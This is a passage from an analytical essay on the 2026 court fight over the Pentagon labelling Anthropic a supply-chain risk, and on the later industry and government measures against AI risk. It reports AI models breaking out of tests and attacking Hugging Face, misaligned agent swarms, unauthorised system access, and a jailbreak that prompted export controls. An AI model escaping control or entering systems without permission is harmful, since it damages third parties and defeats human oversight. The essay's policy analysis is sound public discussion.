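Hegseth made two designations, each under a different law, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its brief to the appeals court in Washington. This explains much of the confusion that followed.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
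| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit and barred other courts from hearing them. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that law in an ordinary trial court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

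On 10 September, Michael accused Anthropic of shopping for a friendly court in California. The Northern District is politically liberal, as Anthropic's lawyers surely knew. But the company is headquartered in San Francisco, and federal law lets a company sue a federal agency where the company is based. Anthropic had no choice of court under the 2018 law.

Lin suspended the 2010-law designation in March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in how the military gets AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that it could lose billions of dollars. So Michael was right to say in September that Anthropic was still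 legally designated a supply-chain risk, even though Lin had by then ruled in its favour.

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin's ruling rests mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people for their speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without that speech.

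The evidence of motive came largely from the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in his. One of the reasons Michael's memo gave for calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat was that the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated that as direct evidence that the Pentagon was punishing speech.

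The government's best reply was that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and nobody punished Anthropic until it refused the contract term. Lin answered that the two restrictions had also been in place for years while officials praised the company. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. The government also undermined its reply by conceding that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract said, because if that was the real fear, signing would not have removed it.

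Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something like the right to compete for federal work. Lin found that Anthropic got neither, and that this mattered because Michael's memo contained an error that the company could have corrected. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. In fact, Anthropic can't access, alter or turn off a model once it has delivered it to the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon must test and approve any new version first. Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates.

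Lin also found that the designation broke the 2010 law. She read that law as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would not be enough. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, though nobody had changed the regulation.

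Her weakest evidence is probably the "very close" email, which she took as a sign that Michael did not believe his own memo. A negotiator can think a supplier is dangerous without a deal and acceptable with one. But that defence is hard to reconcile with the government's concession that a signed contract would not have removed the risk of sabotage.

The ruling was narrow and did not overturn the Pentagon's policy. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If it had just ended the contract and bought from another company, she would have had little to decide.

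### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), starts from Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had more than once "stopped Claude from performing tasks requested by government users", and that the argument over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk to national security. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he was especially troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"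 and making important operations fail.

Katsas rejected both constitutional claims. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon delay notice when national security is urgent, and he found that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then gave it a fair chance to object. On free speech, he held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it wanted more regulation of AI.

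Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). According to the Clearinghouse's summary of her dissent, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That must be an error for "did not", since otherwise she would have been agreeing with Katsas.

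The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws differ. "Any person" covers an American company with no hostile intent more easily than "an adversary" does, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". Lin was also ruling on Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which reached far beyond military systems.

Even so, the majority's reading of the 2018 law seems strained to me. The words before "otherwise manipulate" describe hidden wrongdoing, and courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones beside it. A restriction that the customer can read in the contract doesn't seem to fit that description. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's statements about the law described different threats. Katsas's strongest answer is that nobody can read the restrictions trained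 into Claude the way they can read a contract. Even Anthropic can't list in advance every request that Claude will turn down.

On free speech, the judges disagree about what caused the designation, and different wording in the two laws doesn't explain that. Lin held that the government had not shown it would have punished a company that refused the same term but never spoke publicly, while Katsas thought the refusal was reason enough. No such company exists, so each judge had to infer the cause from the documents. I find Lin's inference more convincing on the public orders, where the officials expressed their reasons as insults, than on the narrower exclusion from Pentagon systems.

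### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress requires, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

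A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The officials, who had served under both parties, included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. As Vincent reported for DefenseScoop on 21 October, they called the Pentagon's security reasons a pretext because it had announced the penalty on social media before doing any of the required work. They also complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully.

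The officials warned that "no other court can revisit" the decision, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over such cases. The warning is roughly right, since the Supreme Court could still review the decision but takes few cases. The decision also matters to companies that have never dealt with Anthropic, because any contractor that refuses a Pentagon demand must now consider that the Pentagon may label it a security risk as well as take its business elsewhere.

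Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought Anthropic's had a good chance. He found three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive, though three is a small number to base a forecast on. The petition was pending when he wrote on 20 November, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

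Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require most companies to do that, but a cautious contractor may find stopping simpler than proving that no Claude-written code has reached a Pentagon system.

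### Moving the classified work

In early March, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The deadline fell at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified AI work had moved, which put the Pentagon slightly behind its original schedule. Lin's injunction may have complicated that schedule, although she never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

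Michael expected the rest to move by the end of September, but nobody seems to have confirmed publicly that it did. He also did not explain what he was counting, so the remaining 10% could have been a few minor systems or the ones hardest to replace.

His regret about relying on a single model was sensible, and he stressed that it was unrelated to the dispute. The leading model changes every few months, so a military tied to one company will sometimes have second-best software even if that company cooperates fully. He told Vincent and other reporters that military users had found xAI's Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. Having several suppliers also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power, because no single company's refusal can stop its work.

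Some staff were less pleased. One official at the conference told Vincent that he paid for Claude himself and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. He mostly blamed those systems, which did not let him build agents or connect AI to his inbox, so his comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

Other parts of the government had meanwhile resolved their differences with Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company was on good terms with the administration again after a "kerfuffle". Michael replied that he was glad "they fixed their issues with the rest of the government", but that the Pentagon still needed software for "all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal.

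That distinction is reasonable in principle, since the Commerce Department does not fight wars, but it was less clear in practice. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. The belief that Anthropic might sabotage military systems is hard to reconcile with giving its newest model to the agency that protects them.

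### Why Coxon's warning is a different quarrel

The contract dispute is about who may limit what the military does with AI, and both sides assume that somebody can. If the Pentagon wins, commanders and government lawyers set the limits. If Anthropic wins, the company sets two of them. Coxon's warning is about future systems that neither side could limit. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build them. A court victory for Anthropic would not address that complaint, because the company could keep its models out of autonomous weapons entirely and continue working towards superintelligence.

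The dispute overlaps with Coxon's warning on one point, which is awkward for Michael. In his memo of 2 March, Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box" that might contain hidden biases. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Coxon starts from much the same premise when he complains that companies train powerful systems without a rigorous understanding of their minds.

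Michael worried about what a hostile company might hide in a model, while Coxon worried about what a model might do that no company intended. But someone who can't detect a flaw an engineer planted probably can't detect one that arose by accident in training. Changing suppliers doesn't help much either. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, which would include its replacements.

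The Pentagon's own case against Anthropic makes it harder to attribute worries about uncontrolled AI to a fear of change. Michael still need not accept Coxon's whole warning, because a model can be too unpredictable for a battlefield without being anywhere near escaping human control.

### What the dispute reveals about Michael's motives

Michael had reasons to resent Anthropic. He had negotiated with the company for three months without reaching an agreement. Two weeks before the conference, Lin had criticized his memo in detail in a public ruling, and Michael was still waiting for the D.C. Circuit's decision. A warning from inside Anthropic could also make the company's caution look wiser and its refusal more justified.

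But if Michael had wanted to attack Anthropic, he would probably have quoted Coxon with approval, since the Pentagon was telling judges at the time that it could not trust the company. He did not do so in any remarks that reporters recorded.

A simpler explanation is that Michael's job is to get AI into military use quickly, and he served an administration that favoured light regulation. An official in that position would probably have said something similar even if Anthropic had signed the contract in February, so the remark is very weak evidence of a grudge.

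Lin's finding of retaliation does not settle whether a grudge led Michael to dismiss Coxon's warning. She ruled on the government's actions in February and March, months before Michael's remarks, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim in its own case. Michael could also hold a grudge and still be right about extinction. Proof of a grudge would be a reason not to take his word for it, and he gave his audience little other support for his view.

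## Markets, industry cooperation and government as remedies

Michael's remedies are worth considering whatever his motives were. According to McBride, Michael thought the free market, collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government could mitigate the harms Coxon described. Over the next three months, companies and officials tried versions of industry collaboration and government engagement, and the planned share sales partly tested the free-market remedy.

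### The free market

Markets, courts and insurers can all push companies to make AI safer without any official having to understand how a model works. Markets do this when the people harmed by a fault also choose what to buy. A law firm will drop a model that invents court cases, so the supplier has a reason to fix it. When a fault harms people other than the buyer, courts can give the company a reason to prevent it by making the company pay for the damage, and insurers can add to this pressure by charging careless companies more.

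Market pressure is weak when outsiders bear the cost. Suppose an AI company could spend $50 million on better security for its tests. Without it, there is a 10% chance that a model breaks out and does $2 billion of damage to other firms, an expected loss to them of $200 million. The AI company itself expects to lose only $20 million in business. The security is well worth buying for everyone as a whole, but a company that considers only its own profits won't spend $50 million to save $20 million. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

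The July break-in roughly fits this pattern. Hugging Face bore the damage, while OpenAI said its own customers were unaffected, so they had little reason to leave.

If the company in the example had to pay for all the damage, it would buy the security, since the expected damage of $200 million is more than the $50 million cost. But no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose instead there is a 0.2% chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is still $200 million, but a company worth $5 billion would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion. Its expected loss is only 0.002 × $5 billion = $10 million, so it would skip the security again. Anthropic and OpenAI are worth far more than $5 billion, so the threat of lawsuits could deter them from causing quite large disasters, though not one that would leave nobody alive to sue.

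AI break-ins are also hard to insure. Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of past accidents, but they have data on very few AI break-ins, and one swarm of agents might harm thousands of policyholders on the same day.

Investors can't price extinction either. Anthropic warned them in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The warning gives investors no reason to prefer another asset, such as farmland, because they would lose that too if humanity died out.

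OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". He may have expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder, a view of commercial pressure closer to Coxon's than to Michael's. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, less than three months after its models attacked Hugging Face.

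Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a better case for market forces than Michael did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies compete to be responsible. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The story flatters his own company, but the mechanism is plausible, because few people can do this research and every company wants them. It could even work for extinction risk, which customers and insurers can't price, if enough researchers care about it. Amodei admits that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and by then he was also asking for laws.

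Customers can also push AI companies to be less cautious. The Pentagon had used its buying power to demand that Anthropic drop restrictions, so Michael had seen for himself that a market supplies what its buyers ask for, whether or not they ask for caution. Those restrictions, however, covered surveillance and weapons rather than loss of control.

### Cooperation between companies

On Saturday 12 September, two days after Michael spoke, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He wanted companies to continue training models but improve capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He gave two reasons for asking now: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that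 within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a technology newsletter, called this the essay's testable claim. It is only partly testable because Amodei forecast only what a swarm could do, so an undamaged internet in September 2027 would not prove him wrong. Controlled tests like the AI Security Institute's would be a better check.

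Amodei also answered an objection that Michael could have raised, that nobody knows what researchers would do with extra time. He thought the objection was fair in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment then, he wrote, would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believed even one or two more years of such work could greatly reduce the risk, though he did not estimate by how much.

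His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
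3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Parekh, the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can remove passages for security, legal, commercial or confidentiality reasons, but the evaluators may say publicly when a removal mattered. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before the summer's break-ins. The right to publish could be valuable in such cases, because an employee whose warning is ignored can resign, as Coxon did, but an evaluator could make the warning public.

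For the second step, Amodei prefers capability "checkpoints" to limits on computing power. For example, a model that can break out of the usual sandboxes would need certified alignment properties before its developer could release it. He considers limits on inputs easier to game, presumably because a company that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model with the same chips. But like Michael's 30-day examination, a checkpoint at release comes too late to stop a break-in during testing. Because self-improvement happens inside a company, the checks would also have to cover internal use.

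The third step has four levels of ambition. According to Parekh, Amodei thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was feasible, but that testing before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He thought a speed limit on self-improvement, modelled on the SALT nuclear arms treaties, was barely possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

#### The replies

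By Saturday night Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX's xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed with the call for a slowdown, and Parekh adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the call was gaining traction. Agreeing did not require any of them to slow down until the others did. Their statements were still useful information, because the race argument assumes that rivals will press on, and these rivals said they would rather not.

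Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented on 10 September, the day of Michael's remarks, so he was rejecting the general mood rather than Amodei's plan. Parekh sided with Huang and called his outlook pragmatic. Nvidia sells chips to companies in the AI race, which gives Huang a commercial reason to dislike a slowdown. Amodei also has commercial interests, since a slowdown that bound every company could protect Anthropic's position.

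The better argument for Huang's side is that slowing down can't gain American companies more time for safety work than the length of their lead over Chinese companies. If the Americans are 12 months ahead and drop to half speed while the Chinese continue at full speed, the Chinese catch up after 24 months. The Americans make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain 12 months for safety work. Stopping completely would also gain them 12 months, because the Chinese would catch up in 12 months. They could gain more only if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models and slows down when American progress does.

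Amodei accepts this limit, so he wants to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and cracking down on smuggling and model theft. His plan to slow AI down therefore includes much of what a Pentagon official would want anyway, though it may also make China less willing to join the third step.

#### Antitrust and verification

American competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back better models for six months, a court might treat the agreement as a safety measure or as a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had suggested. Amodei's plan includes an antitrust waiver for this reason. So collaboration between companies, Michael's second remedy, needs permission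 from the government, his third, at least when the collaboration would slow the race.

Each company must also be able to check that the others are complying. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, which is why Amodei considers the embedded evaluators the key to any deal. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. They also have legal powers, while METR has only the access a company chooses to give it.

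By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei then proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is close to what Coxon had asked of the companies "at minimum". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists OpenAI among those who also want pacing. But he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

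The companies do not appear to have reached any agreement to limit their speed. By 1 December the AI Security Institute had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra, an update to the model OpenAI had released in September. Perhaps OpenAI would have moved faster without the September promises, but nobody outside the company could tell. Michael may not have meant a slowdown when he spoke of collaboration, and the companies did make some progress in sharing safety practices that autumn, mostly because the White House arranged it.

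### Government

The administration had compelled an AI company to act well before Michael recommended engagement. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*. Export controls normally restrict what a company can sell abroad, but this order shut both models down altogether, presumably because a company can hardly offer a model over the internet and keep every foreigner from using it.

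Officials blamed a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) that Amazon had reported to them. They complained that when they wanted Amodei to shut the models down, he explained why he saw no need to. The models were off the market for 20 days, and Parekh writes that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. He adds that outside experts thought the jailbreak report applied to every frontier model. The episode showed that the government can stop a release within hours, but it gave no proof that officials can judge which releases should be stopped.

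By early August the White House was also working with companies on safety measures it kept secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" and that technology companies were offering ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue.

#### The Accord

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so Huang signed as well. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

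*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks the companies agreed to. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release. They cover biological, chemical and hacking risks, and are supposed to prevent models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. By then, Anthropic had reported a fourth case of its models entering an outside system without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

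The "hoax" remark is compatible with the Accord, since someone can dismiss the risk of extinction and still want to keep models out of other people's computers. But the president signed a document about monitoring the alignment of models during training less than three weeks after one of his officials had attributed the worry to fear of data centres and fear of change.

The Accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later. They may already be under slightly more than moral pressure, because a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face lawsuits from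 investors it misled.

Every layer of oversight depends on the company it is supposed to restrain, which writes the controls, employs the internal team and hires the auditor. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, but they audit against detailed legal standards, and no such standards exist yet for AI.

#### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president, JD Vance, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Michael is one of its four leaders. The force has no statutory authority, so it cannot itself fine a company or order a model off the market (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its members can, however, use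 the powers of their own departments.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, for Semafor, that it asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest any of this official work comes to Coxon's subject.

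Clayton may also allow the industry to set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have such a body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Supervision by a regulator allows an industry body to punish its members when it could otherwise do little more than complain.

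On 3 December, after a meeting with the task force, the six companies accepted dates for the Accord. By 31 December, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face.

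Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. An annual audit would also be a poor defence against agents that do their damage in days. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would be better placed to notice such damage, though only Anthropic had promised to admit them on those terms. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so no one could yet judge the results.

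#### Senator Sanders's pause

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wanted to go much further. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, he said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Huamani reported. He had not yet released the text, and Congress had passed no such law by early December.

A compulsory pause would solve two of the problems above. Companies obeying a law would need no antitrust waiver, and none would lose ground to an American rival by being careful. A pause would also address loss of control more directly than anything in the Accord, and it resembles the temporary ban that Coxon thought might be necessary. But it would not bind China, and by the arithmetic above it would stop being useful once the American lead ran out. The drafters would also have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court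 to recognise an attempt to build it. Amodei wants companies to slow down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The administration praised self-policing, so it was unlikely to support a pause.

### Which dangers the measures address

Most of the legally binding measures deal with misuse or China. Measures aimed at loss of control were still voluntary or only proposed in early December.

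| Measure | Main danger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Misuse after a jailbreak | Used in June, for 20 days |
| Michael's 30-day government examination | Misuse against power grids, hospitals and the like | Voluntary |
| Limits on chip sales to China | China's military and AI progress | Law, which Amodei wants to tighten |
| Crackdown on stolen models | Espionage | Part of Amodei's proposal |
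| Embedded evaluators | Loss of control | Under way at Anthropic |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Loss of control | Part of Amodei's proposal |
| Accord's controls and audits | Misuse and loss of control | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December |
| Sanders's pause | Loss of control | Announced, not law |

The categories overlap, because a thief who steals a model can also remove its safeguards and run it carelessly. Measures against espionage therefore reduce the other two dangers. The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help if an escaped system crossed a border, no matter who built it.

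The pattern fits Michael's priorities, since he ranks misuse and foreign adversaries high. It also arises because officials know how to stop a shipment of chips, while no agreed test yet exists for certifying a model as controllable.

### Whether Michael changed his position

The Information reported that in an October interview Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. His position had probably changed little, although this sounds much tougher than "engagement". That word was McBride's paraphrase, and Michael may have said something firmer. By September he had written the memo behind Anthropic's supply-chain designation, and the administration he served had used export controls to take two models off the market. He most likely always took engagement with the government to mean talks backed by the threat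 of compulsion.

His threat also depended on cooperation rather than safety. A company could answer every official's call, hand over each model for inspection and still race towards superintelligence. In the same interview he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Yet on 3 December he attended the meeting at which officials agreed safety deadlines with the six companies, including Anthropic. He evidently saw no contradiction in refusing to buy from a company while negotiating with it over how to keep its models under control.

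His view of the danger may have shifted more than his choice of remedies. He told The Information, "You can't give models the control over humans," whereas in September the reporters quoted nothing from him about people losing control. The remark falls short of agreeing with Coxon, who feared systems that would take control without anyone's permission. A government can forbid people from giving models control, but a threat of export controls could help against the systems Coxon feared only by making their developers more careful beforehand.
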